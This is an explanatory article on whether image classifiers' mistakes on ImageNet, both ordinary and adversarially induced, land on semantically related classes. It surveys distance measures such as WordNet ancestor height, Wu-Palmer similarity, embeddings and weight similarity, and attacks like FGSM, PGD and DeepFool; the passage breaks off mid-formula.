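# Are Image Classifiers' Mistakes Semantically Sensible? Where Misclassified and Adversarial Images Land

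## Classifiers, mistakes and adversarial images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "beagle", "fire truck" or "strawberry". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of photographs that people have labelled. Researchers usually grade a classifier by counting how many of its answers match the labels. This treats every wrong answer alike, even though many people would mistake one breed of dog for another and nobody with normal sight would mistake a dog for a container ship. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) used these two errors in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* to argue that some confusions do less harm than others.

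Classifiers may make different sorts of errors on ordinary photographs than on photographs altered very slightly to cause a mistake. The sort of error they make on altered photographs depends heavily on how the alteration works.

### Scores and predicted classes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For Inception v3, a Google network common in the experiments of the 2010s, the list has 299 × 299 × 3 entries, or about 268,000. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The last layer yields one raw score per class, called a logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

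$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating $p_i$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The predicted class is the one with the highest $p_i$, and the true class is the image's label in the dataset. A mistake is a case where the two differ.

The other scores are also informative. The top-k classes are the k classes with the highest scores, so the top-5 classes for a photograph of a husky might be five northern dog breeds, or four breeds and a sled. When the classifier is right, the second-place class is the wrong answer that needs the smallest rise in score to reach the top.

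Russakovsky and colleagues used top-5 scoring because each image had only one label, although a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. A program could output five classes, and its answer counted as correct if the labelled class was among them. Top-1 error is stricter because it is based only on the program's first choice.

### ImageNet and its dogs

Nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs sorted by the concepts in WordNet. WordNet is a dictionary-like hierarchy that places specific concepts beneath general ones, such as a breed beneath "dog" and "dog" beneath "animal". By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. Its organisers chose 1,000 of those concepts for a yearly competition that began in 2010. In papers on classifiers, "ImageNet" generally refers to this smaller set, which since 2012 has had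 about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Two choices by the organisers affect every study of wrong answers. They picked the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet. As a result, there is no class "dog", and a classifier that detects a dog must still name a breed. Then in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. Dogs make up roughly an eighth of the classes on any count, though the exact number varies. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, work with 117 dog classes, while Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*,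 put 130 classes under the heading "canine".

This imbalance raises the rate of mild errors expected by chance. If wrong answers fell at random on the other 999 classes, a misclassified canine would land on another canine 129 times in 999, or about 13% of the time, using Ozbulak and colleagues' groups. For a misclassified cat, the figure would be about 1.2%, because their feline group has only 13 classes. A high share of dog-for-dog errors is therefore less impressive than an equal share of cat-for-cat errors. Dogs also weigh heavily in any overall average, since 120 breeds with 50 images each supply 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

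People find the breeds hard too. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported the first program to beat the estimated human top-5 error of 5.1%, notes that most people recognise a dog at once but struggle to name its breed. Such fine distinctions were one of the two main sources of human error on the dataset. A classifier that confuses two breeds is therefore making a mistake that a competent person might well make.

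### What makes an image adversarial

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's answer by altering an image so little that a viewer would hardly notice. They named the results "adversarial examples". In the form that Ozbulak and colleagues give, an image $x$ with an added alteration $\delta$ is adversarial for a classifier $G$ if

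$$G(x+\delta) \neq G(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The first condition requires the predicted class to change. The second limits the size of the change to the image to at most $\epsilon$, and $p$ indicates how size is measured. Under $L_\infty$, size is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. Under $L_2$, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and under $L_0$, it is the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these perfectly measures what people notice.

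The definition doesn't mention the true class, so an image that the classifier already had wrong could count as "adversarial" if an alteration corrected the classifier's answer. Careful studies therefore start only from images that the classifier gets right. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) treats an ordinary misclassified photograph as an adversarial image whose alteration has size zero. On this view, ordinary and adversarial mistakes lie on a single scale, which is one reason to study which classes the classifier assigns in both cases.

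In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small alterations can cause a misclassification because their effects add up across pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts each value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum will raise the score by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this increase grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even when $\epsilon$ is small. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its shifts cancel out on average. Neural networks are not entirely linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs are close enough for the same reasoning to apply.

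An untargeted attack tries to make a classifier choose any wrong class, while a targeted attack tries to make it choose a class the attacker picked beforehand. In one targeted attack, Szegedy and colleagues altered a varied set of images so that a network labelled them all "ostrich". Because the attacker picks the class, the label reveals little about which classes the network tends to confuse. Most of the evidence on where adversarial images land therefore comes from untargeted attacks.

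Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With full access, including to the weights, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Without it, the attacker can make the image using another model and hope that it also works on the intended one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues observed even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Ozbulak and colleagues distinguish targeted from untargeted transfer. Suppose an attacker uses model A to alter a photo of a beagle so that model A classifies it as a teapot. If model B also classifies it as a teapot, the transfer is targeted. If model B assigns it a third class that the attacker didn't choose, perhaps another hound, the transfer is untargeted. On ImageNet, targeted transfer is much rarer than untargeted transfer.

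### Five attacks

Common attacks all use a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an image. It is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. The resulting image is $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$, where $x$ is the original image, $J$ is the loss and $y$ is the true class.

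**PGD** (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the size limit after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They also used it for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images to help it resist them.

**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) sets no fixed limit on how much an image can change. It treats the borders between classes as flat near the image, calculates which border is closest, steps towards it, and repeats until the predicted class changes. In the paper's opening example, the prediction changes from whale to turtle. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the period, the average alteration had about 0.2% of the image's magnitude, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

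**The Carlini-Wagner attack** also keeps the alteration small, but its original form is designed to make the classifier output a chosen class. It minimises the sum of the alteration's size and a penalty that applies until the chosen class has the highest logit. An adjustable margin can require that logit to exceed the others by a larger amount, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

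A **universal perturbation** is a single alteration that changes a classifier's prediction on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds one by going through a set of images. Whenever an image still keeps its class, the method adds the smallest further change that would move it across a decision boundary, while keeping the total perturbation within a limit. With one perturbation per network and no pixel value shifted by more than 10 on a scale of 255, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted class changes) was 78% to 94% on the ImageNet validation set, depending on the network.

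A fooling rate, like an error rate, does not reflect which class the new prediction is. Mopuri and colleagues object to it for this reason. They single out ImageNet, where the rate can mislead because many classes are similar and an attack can score highly by swapping one breed for another. The five attacks favour different kinds of wrong class because of their objectives.

### Two meanings of "semantic space"

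Calling an error sensible or absurd assumes that classes can be near to or far from one another. Researchers call this idea "semantic space", but they mean two different things by the phrase.

One way to measure how close two classes are in meaning is to use the relations among their labels. In the WordNet hierarchy, two breeds of dog share a concept just above them, whereas a dog and a container ship share only concepts near the top. Another way is to use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from the contexts in which the words appear. Words with related meanings have similar vectors. Both methods give a distance between "beagle" and "container ship" without using any images or a classifier.

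Images can also be compared by how a network represents them. Each layer turns an image into a list of activations, and some images produce similar lists. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the photographs that most strongly activated a single unit, then for those that most strongly activated a random combination of units. The photographs in each group had recognisable features in common, and the random combinations did as well as the single units. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains the semantic information, much as the space of word vectors does. Many researchers had used distance between activations to approximate visual similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial images show this measure is not fully reliable, because two images can look identical to a person but belong to entirely different classes in the network's representation.

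The two spaces often agree, since things of the same kind tend to look alike, but not always. Brain coral and jackfruit are far apart in WordNet because one is an animal and the other a fruit, but both have a rounded, knobbly surface. Mopuri and colleagues found that GoogLeNet confuses them under DeepFool. Their similar appearance makes this error easy to understand, even though it is absurd judged by the labels. From here on, "semantic distance" means distance between labels.

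Hosseini and Poovendran use "semantic" in a different sense. Their "semantic adversarial examples" are images with large, visible colour shifts that leave the object recognisable, such as a green horse. Here "semantic" refers to what stays the same in the picture, not to how far the wrong class is from the true one.

### The sled dog remark

Soon after adversarial attacks appeared, researchers noticed that the errors they cause can be mild. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They began with two untargeted attacks, FGSM and a repeated version of it close to PGD. They wrote that such methods are good enough for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures of things like ships and frogs), which each have ten distinct classes. On ImageNet,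 however, these methods can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" introduced a targeted attack to produce "more interesting mistakes". The attack pushes an image toward the class the network scores lowest for the unaltered version. That class usually has little in common with the true one. The paper's example is a dog mistaken for an airplane.

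Kurakin and colleagues offered the remark as a reason for the new attack but gave no count to support it, and one can't be worked out from their accuracy figures. On the 50,000 validation images, FGSM at its smallest setting halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. For many images, then, the true class was no longer among the five highest scores, but accuracy would have fallen by the same amount whether those five classes were other dog breeds or unrelated objects.

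## Measuring how far a wrong label is from the right one

Checking the sled dog remark by Kurakin and colleagues requires a number for the distance between two classes. Researchers use at least six such measures. Some come from a hierarchy of concepts, some from text and some from the classifier itself, and two measures can rank the same two mistakes in opposite orders.

### Height of the lowest common ancestor

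The usual measure for ordinary mistakes uses a tree of concepts with the classifier's classes at its tips. The distance between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the most specific concept that contains both. A concept's height is the number of steps from it down to the furthest tip below it. A correct answer has distance 0. If "dog" has only breeds directly beneath it, confusing two breeds has distance 1. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) returned to this measure after years in which most papers on classifiers reported only accuracy. It uses a subset of ImageNet with 608 classes in a tree of height 13, so the worst possible mistake has distance 13.

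Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the scale is logarithmic, so its steps are larger than they look. In a tree where every concept splits in two, an ancestor of height 6 covers 64 classes and an ancestor of height 7 covers 128.

The measure depends heavily on the shape of the tree. Because height is measured down to the furthest tip, the many levels between "animal" and the dog breeds put two classes directly beneath "animal" as far apart as any two animals can be. iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, does not have this problem because its biological taxonomy places all 1,010 classes at the same level. WordNet is much less regular. It isn't a tree, since a concept can have several parents, and Bertinetto and colleagues had to alter it slightly before using it. Karthik and colleagues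 add that work of this kind treats every link in the hierarchy as equally important, which nobody has shown to be right.

### Wu-Palmer similarity and other WordNet scores

Wu-Palmer similarity uses depth, which runs from the top of the hierarchy downwards. If $c$ is the lowest common ancestor of classes $a$ and $b$, then

$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)} .$$

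The measure takes two WordNet concepts and gives a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for closer concepts. In an invented taxonomy, two breeds at depth 13 that share a parent at depth 12 have a similarity of (2 × 12)/(13 + 13), or 0.92. A dog at depth 13 and a truck at depth 11 whose closest shared ancestor is at depth 3 have a similarity of (2 × 3)/(13 + 11), or 0.25.

Real WordNet paths are less tidy. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, list the full paths for three ImageNet classes, with the topmost concept, "entity", at depth 1. The golden retriever is at depth 18, the garbage truck at 12 and the coral reef at 8. The formula gives these similarities:

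| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Wu-Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever, garbage truck | "whole", depth 4 | 8/30 = 0.27 |
| Golden retriever, coral reef | "object", depth 3 | 6/26 = 0.23 |
| Garbage truck, coral reef | "object", depth 3 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The truck comes out closer to the reef than to the dog, even though the truck and the dog share a more specific ancestor. This happens because WordNet classifies dogs in such detail that the dog is 18 levels deep, which enlarges the denominator. Between close relatives, greater depth raises the similarity instead. Two classes at depth $d$ with the same parent have a similarity of $1-1/d$, which is 0.80 at depth 5 and 0.94 at depth 18. Confusing two siblings therefore looks like a worse mistake in parts of WordNet with few levels than it does among the dogs.

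Path similarity avoids this last effect. It is $1/(1+\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the number of links on the shortest route between two concepts, so any two siblings score 1/3. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, prefer it because an earlier study found that it matched human judgements of relatedness better than other measures did. It is also biased, because a route through a finely divided region contains more links, which lowers the score.

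*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) describes practical problems that all WordNet scores share. Someone has to match each class name to the right WordNet concept by hand. When Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski did this for another dataset, the default entry for "plate" was home plate in baseball, while the photographs showed dishes. Also, because path lengths and depths are whole numbers, many pairs get exactly the same score, especially pairs that are far apart. WordNet can therefore identify a beagle's near relatives but is little help in judging whether a teapot or a container ship is further from a beagle.

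### Word vectors and embeddings of class names

Text offers a finer scale. The usual way to compare two word vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} .$$

The cosine similarity between two class names' word vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Computing it requires only the two names, not a hierarchy. But words that occur together get similar vectors even if they name different kinds of thing, so "husky" may be close to "sled". A simple word vector also merges the senses of a word. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and both get the same vector. Rare names may have no vector at all. Bertinetto and colleagues left a word-vector method out of their iNaturalist tests because the text used to create the vectors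 didn't contain that dataset's class names.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte replaced word vectors with embeddings, the lists of numbers a larger trained network uses to represent a whole phrase such as "school bus". They took embeddings from two language models, BERT and TinyLLAMA, and from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and compared class names by the same cosine. This gives a continuous score for every pair and needs no matching by hand. However, a cosine of 0.6 between two embeddings is harder to explain than a Wu-Palmer score, which anyone can trace to a named ancestor. Because CLIP learned from pictures as well as text, its distances between names may also partly reflect how the things look, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who wants to keep meaning and appearance separate.

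### The classifier's own weights

The fifth measure comes from the last layer of the classifier under test. That layer has one list of weights $W_c$ for each class $c$, and the class's logit is highest when the activations of the layer before follow the same pattern as these weights. Mopuri and colleagues therefore treat $W_c$ as the network's template for the class and compare two templates by their cosine:

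$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j)=\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert} .$$

They call the result visual similarity because the network learned its templates from images alone. Computing it requires only the trained weights. In GoogLeNet, the values range from about −0.25 to 1.

Researchers disagree about whether one network's class similarities can be used in place of another's. Mopuri and colleagues say that the four networks they tested agree closely, because the variance of a class pair's similarity across the networks averages only $6\times10^{-4}$. But that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is weaker evidence of agreement when nearly all the similarities are below 0.1. Filus and Cruz-Duarte say that the similarity structure varies from model to model, so it can't be used as a common standard for comparing them.

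A deeper problem is that the measure is circular. If a network has learned to treat two unrelated classes as alike, confusing them will count as a mild mistake. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski found such pairs when they linked the most similar templates in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One network linked "coral reef" to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs, and to the bolete, a mushroom that grows in coral-like clumps. Another linked the toucan to the green mamba, a snake, perhaps because both have green markings and similar surroundings. Weight similarity can help explain why a network made a mistake, but it can't show that the mistake was reasonable.

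### Ranks instead of distances

Filus and Domańska (2023), in *NetSat*, introduced the Dissimilarity Metric, which converts similarities into ranks. For each true class, sort all the other classes from most to least similar. Then find the predicted class in that list. Its position is the rank $r$, which is 1 for the most similar class and $K-1$ for the least similar of $K$ classes, while a correct answer has rank 0. Dividing by $K-1$ and averaging over $N$ images gives

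$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r(y_i,\hat y_i)}{K-1},$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the predicted class. The metric is 0 if every answer is right and 1 if every answer is the worst available. On ImageNet, a classifier that always chose the class most similar to the true one would score about 0.001.

The original version takes its similarities from the weights of the network under test. Filus and Żarski extended it to any table of similarities, including WordNet's. They also added a version for wrong answers only, which divides DM by the error rate.

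Ranks can be used to compare measures that have different scales. For each ImageNet class, Filus and Cruz-Duarte took the class that each measure rated most similar and looked up its rank in the vision networks' similarity lists. The choices made with CLIP and with Wu-Palmer, which is based on the WordNet dictionary, ranked nearest the top, and those made with TinyLLAMA, a small language model, ranked furthest from it.

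The drawback of ranks is that they don't show how much more similar one class is than the next. Suppose the list for a beagle begins with the 119 other breeds. Confusing the beagle with the last of them scores 119/999, or 0.12. A class with no close relatives in ImageNet may have something quite unrelated in second place, yet that mistake scores only 0.002. Confusing two dog breeds can therefore score as a worse mistake than confusing two unrelated classes, because ImageNet contains so many breeds. Tied WordNet scores are a further problem, because the order of tied classes depends only on the sorting program.

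### Three measures for attacks

Mopuri and colleagues proposed three measures to replace the fooling rate with something more informative. The measures compare the class predicted before an attack with the class predicted after it. Because the researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, the class predicted before the attack is also the true class.

**FR@K**, the fooling rate at rank K, is the share of images whose original class drops out of the top K classes after an attack. FR@1 is the ordinary fooling rate. If an attack on a photo of a beagle leaves "beagle" in second place, it succeeds under FR@1 and fails under FR@2. The measure shows how thoroughly an attack removes the evidence for the right answer, but it doesn't depend on what the new answer means. *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (Zhang, 2022) later used much the same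 test. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (Ganeshan, 2019) had already proposed two related ranks, the old class's position after the attack and the new class's position before it. The second rank helps show where adversarial images land, since a value of 2 means that the new class was already in second place before the attack.

**QI-Wup** gives an image a score of 1 if the Wu-Palmer similarity between its old and new classes is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. An attack's score is the average over all images. **QI-Vis** replaces Wu-Palmer similarity with weight similarity. For targeted attacks, Mopuri and colleagues suggest comparing the new class with the target instead, so that an attack aimed at "ostrich" still gets credit for producing another large bird.

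The thresholds are 0.7 for QI-Wup and 0.1 for QI-Vis, which use different scales. Wu-Palmer scores are high even for unrelated things, with half of all ImageNet class pairs exceeding 0.4, while weight similarities are mostly close to zero. About 95% of class pairs fall below each threshold, though the QI-Vis figure comes from GoogLeNet alone. A change of class therefore counts as mild only if the old and new classes are among the most similar 5% or so of pairs. Mopuri and colleagues chose these thresholds because the curve of similarities bends sharply there, and they note that a user could choose others to suit the application.

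If an attack changed every prediction to a class drawn at random, QI-Wup would be about 0.95, so a score near that level means the new classes bear almost no relation to the old ones. A low score is harder to interpret. Images whose predicted class doesn't change contribute 0, so QI-Wup can never exceed the fooling rate. An attack that fools 30% of images and changes all their labels to unrelated classes scores 0.30, and so does one that fools every image but changes 70% of the labels to closely related classes and the rest to unrelated ones. The fooling rate distinguishes the two cases.

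### Averaging over mistakes or over images

Mistake severity, the most widely used summary of ordinary errors, has a similar problem. It is the average semantic distance between the true and predicted classes, taken over wrong answers only. Karthik and colleagues showed that a classifier can lower its mistake severity by making more mistakes.

Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong and every error has height 6. Its severity, the average height over errors alone, is 6, and its average height over all 100 images, counting correct answers as 0, is 1.2. A second classifier makes the same 20 errors plus 20 more of height 1, so it is worse on every image where the two differ. Yet its severity is better, at 140/40, or 3.5, while its all-image average is worse, at 1.4.

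In general, let the first classifier make $m$ mistakes with total height $d_h$, and let the second add $n$ mistakes with total height $d_l$. Then

$$\frac{d_h+d_l}{m+n}\le\frac{d_h}{m}\quad\text{whenever}\quad\frac{d_l}{n}\le\frac{d_h}{m} .$$

Severity falls as long as the extra mistakes are milder on average than the old ones.

Bertinetto and colleagues report real cases in which severity fell while the error rate rose. On their ImageNet subset, a network with standard training got 31.6% of images wrong, with a severity of 6.97. A network trained to arrange images according to the hierarchy had a lower severity, 6.69, but it got 41.5% wrong, and its average over all images was higher, at 2.78 compared with 2.20. If the second network kept all of the first one's errors, its extra errors had an average height of about 5.8, so they weren't especially mild. The results for the same two methods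 on iNaturalist fit the objection better. Severity fell from 2.43 to 2.11 while the error rate rose from 44% to 60%, and under the same assumption the extra errors had an average height of only about 1.2. Karthik and colleagues also plotted the number of mistakes at each height for other hierarchy-based methods, and found that severe mistakes stayed about as common as before while mild ones became more common.

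They recommend the all-image average instead. It has a weakness too. It equals the error rate multiplied by the severity, and error rates vary much more between classifiers than severity does, so it mostly reflects the error rate and shows little about the kind of mistake a classifier makes. Bertinetto and colleagues found that it rose almost in a straight line with top-1 error. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had dropped a hierarchical score because it ranked the entries in the same order as plain error did.

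It is better to report the error rate with both the average severity over mistakes and the average over all images, as *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) does, or to count the mistakes at each height in the class hierarchy. Two classifiers with the same error rate can be compared directly on severity. So can two attacks that each fool the classifier on nearly every image, because the two averages are then almost the same.

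Another variant, the average hierarchical distance at k, is the mean height between the true class and each of the top k classes. It measures how sensible a classifier's alternatives are even when its first answer is correct. Karthik and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system classifying a pole. A top three of pole, lamppost and tree is better than pole, person and building, although both have the right answer in first place. The score can't reach zero for k above 1, because at least k − 1 of the classes must be wrong.

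### The chance rate

Many studies use a simpler count than any of these: the share of wrong answers that stay within the true class's broad group, such as dogs or birds. To interpret that share, one needs the chance rate, which is the share of within-group errors expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over all other classes. For a true class in a group of $g$ classes, out of $K$ in total, it is

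$$\frac{g-1}{K-1} .$$

The earlier figures for canines and cats come from this calculation, which gives a chance rate of 11.6% for the 117 dog classes of Mopuri and colleagues. If 60% of wrong labels fell within the correct label's group, that would be about five times the chance rate for dogs but about fifty times the chance rate for cats.

Over a whole dataset, the chance rate is the average of this figure across classes, and it depends strongly on how broad the groups are. Ten equal groups of 100 classes give 9.9%. Dividing the 1,000 classes into 400 animals and 600 other things gives 52%, so a classifier for which half of all mistakes "stay within the category" could be erring at random.

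The even spread is a simplification, because classifiers wrongly choose some classes often for all kinds of images. If a classifier gave half of all its wrong answers to dog breeds whatever the picture showed, it would label half of its misclassified dogs as other dogs even if it were insensitive to what dogs have in common. A stricter baseline keeps the same wrong answers but shuffles them among the images. Distance measures also have chance levels. A randomly chosen wrong class ranks halfway down the list on average, so the errors-only Dissimilarity Metric would be about 0.5 by chance.

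Bertinetto and colleagues also ran a control on the hierarchy itself. They shuffled the iNaturalist taxonomy so that it kept its structure but no longer reflected how the species are related, then repeated their training and measured heights on the shuffled version. The wrong labels were much farther from the right ones, even for networks trained to respect the shuffled taxonomy. The real taxonomy must therefore correspond to something in the photographs.

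### Do things with related meanings look alike?

A classifier sees only pixels. Its mistakes can follow the meaning of labels only so far as things with related meanings look alike. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, tested this on an early release of ImageNet with 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. They measured semantic distance with the Jiang-Conrath formula,

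$$D_{JC}(S,T)=2\log p(c)-\log p(S)-\log p(T),$$

where $p$ is the share of all images that a category contains and $c$ is the lowest common ancestor of categories $S$ and $T$. The distance is large when the ancestor is much bigger than the two categories, because belonging to a huge category is a weak thing to have in common. Carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish. (Bertinetto and colleagues tried this measure too, and found no meaningful difference from ancestor height.)

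Deselaers and Ferrari measured visual distance with GIST, a list of 960 numbers that describes the direction and scale of edges in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. For each pair of categories, they averaged the GIST lists of one category and measured how far the other category's images lay from that average. They left out pairs in which one category contains the other, since such pairs share images.

For whole photographs, average visual distance grew with semantic distance throughout the range, partly because of the backgrounds. Dogs and horses often stand on the same grass, which makes their photographs more alike, whereas animals and manufactured objects appear in very different settings. When Deselaers and Ferrari cropped the images to the object, which they could do for 548 categories, visual distance rose steeply among closely related categories and then levelled off at semantic distances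 above about 20.

This levelling off affects every measure in this section, because semantic distance is a fair guide to appearance only among close relatives. Among distant classes, a classifier that relies on appearance should be about as likely to choose a given wrong class at height 9 as one at height 12, so small differences between large average distances mean little. The GIST lists predate modern neural networks, which can detect similarities that edge directions don't capture, but Deselaers and Ferrari saw the same trend with colours and with small local patches. Their curves are also averages over many pairs, and individual pairs can differ widely from them.

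Brain coral and jackfruit are such a pair. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.46, below the 0.7 threshold, so a confusion between them is severe under QI-Wup. Their weight similarity in GoogLeNet is 0.23, above the 0.1 threshold, so the same confusion is mild under QI-Vis. "Jackfruit" was already ranked second before the attack. Mopuri and colleagues found further cases where the setting seems to be responsible. GoogLeNet gives eggnog and mixing bowls a weight similarity of 0.25, presumably because photographs of eggnog usually include a bowl, and it confuses yurts with alps, which have a similar outline and the same surroundings of sky and landscape. They describe such cases as uncommon and say that a network's top-ranked classes are generally close both semantically and visually.

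Conversely, objects that people group by use can share a label but look nothing alike. Deselaers and Ferrari looked for the single image that best represents each category, and the categories with the poorest representatives were mostly manufactured objects defined by their function, such as grates. A classifier may therefore mislabel a grate for reasons that the label's position in WordNet doesn't explain.

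Two classes can look alike but be far apart in meaning, so a large semantic distance alone is weak evidence that a classifier failed to detect what is in the picture. Labeling a knobbly fruit as a knobbly coral suggests that the classifier detected the surface correctly but chose the wrong class. Visual similarity does not explain labeling a dog as a fire truck, since the two differ in both appearance and meaning. Weight similarity can help distinguish these cases, but it comes from the network that made the mistake, so the claim that two things look alike also needs support from human viewers or an independent model.

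These measures do not account for harm. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be neighbours in any taxonomy and look almost identical, so confusing them would count as a mild error on every measure here.

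## Ordinary mistakes: which classes they fall into

If a classifier already confuses breeds of sled dog in ordinary photographs, an attack can easily make it confuse them again. To judge what an attack adds, we therefore need to know which classes mistakes fall into on unaltered images. On ImageNet, most wrong answers from good classifiers name something close to the true class, and many answers counted as wrong are actually right. A small share of the mistakes would look absurd to almost anyone.

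### Word vectors and three older networks

In *Words as a window*, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021) used word vectors to grade the mistakes of three ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16 from 2014, and Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 from 2015. For each misclassified image, they computed the cosine between the word vectors of the true and predicted classes. The vectors came from SkipGram, a model trained on news text to predict the words around a given word.

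The average cosine was 0.22 for VGG-16, 0.27 for Inception-v3 and 0.29 for ResNet-50. A higher cosine means the classes are closer in meaning, so on average, VGG-16's mistakes were the furthest in meaning from the correct class.

One mild mistake in the paper is confusing a catamaran with a trimaran, since both are boats with more than one hull. VGG-16 also called a swing a prison, although the cosine between those two classes is only 0.02. Another image, labeled "washer", was classified as "tabby", but it shows both a washing machine and a cat, and both classes were among the network's top five. The paper describes this last case inconsistently. The text calls the two classes very dissimilar and attributes the mistake to VGG-16, while the caption lists the image among the mild mistakes of the other two networks.

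Dharmaretnam and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is. The averages are also hard to interpret without an average for random pairs of classes. A score of 0.29 would be strong evidence that VGG-16 tends to confuse classes with similar meanings if random pairs averaged 0.05, but weak evidence if they averaged 0.20, because its mistakes would then be close to random. SkipGram also had vectors for only 838 of the 1,000 classes.

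Another experiment in the paper does have a chance level, but it tests the networks' activations rather than their mistakes. It compares two classes at a time, such as "beagle" and "teapot". Each class has two lists: how similar its image's activations are to those of every other class, and how similar its word vector is to every other word vector. The test succeeds if pairing each class's activation list with its own word-vector list gives a better overall match than pairing it with the other class's. Chance is 50%, and success rates rose unevenly from the networks' early layers to their late ones.

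Dharmaretnam and colleagues then shuffled the labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and trained the network FractalNet on it. The network memorised 99.9% of the training images, but its success rate on the test stayed low. Networks therefore don't match word meanings automatically, but they do when the labels correspond to real kinds of things. This is a reason to expect the mistakes of networks trained on real labels to lean towards related classes.

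### Severity as error rates fell

VGG-16 was the least accurate of the three networks and made the worst mistakes, but Bertinetto and colleagues found little sign that mistakes generally become milder as accuracy rises. For a series of well-known ImageNet networks, they plotted the error rate and the distribution of mistakes by the height of the lowest common ancestor. The error rate fell sharply over the years, but the distribution hardly changed, so a newer network's mistakes were about as likely to be absurd as an older one's.

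They also compared the mistakes with a random baseline, which the word-vector study didn't do. They drew random pairs of ImageNet images and plotted the heights between their classes. The resulting distribution somewhat resembled the one for the networks' mistakes but differed substantially, so the networks' wrong answers weren't random.

All the networks in both studies date from before 2020. A later and larger comparison, *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare et al., 2024), helps reconcile their findings. It measured mistake severity for 36 classifiers trained on ImageNet. More accurate models made milder mistakes, and a linear fit on accuracy explains 97% of the variation in severity. But severity falls only slightly as accuracy rises. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.3%, while severity fell from 6.64 to 6.54. Someone comparing two distributions by eye could easily miss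 a change that small.

The units need some explanation. Shi and colleagues use the information content of concepts, and with their definition the distance between two classes works out as

$$D = \log_2 m ,$$

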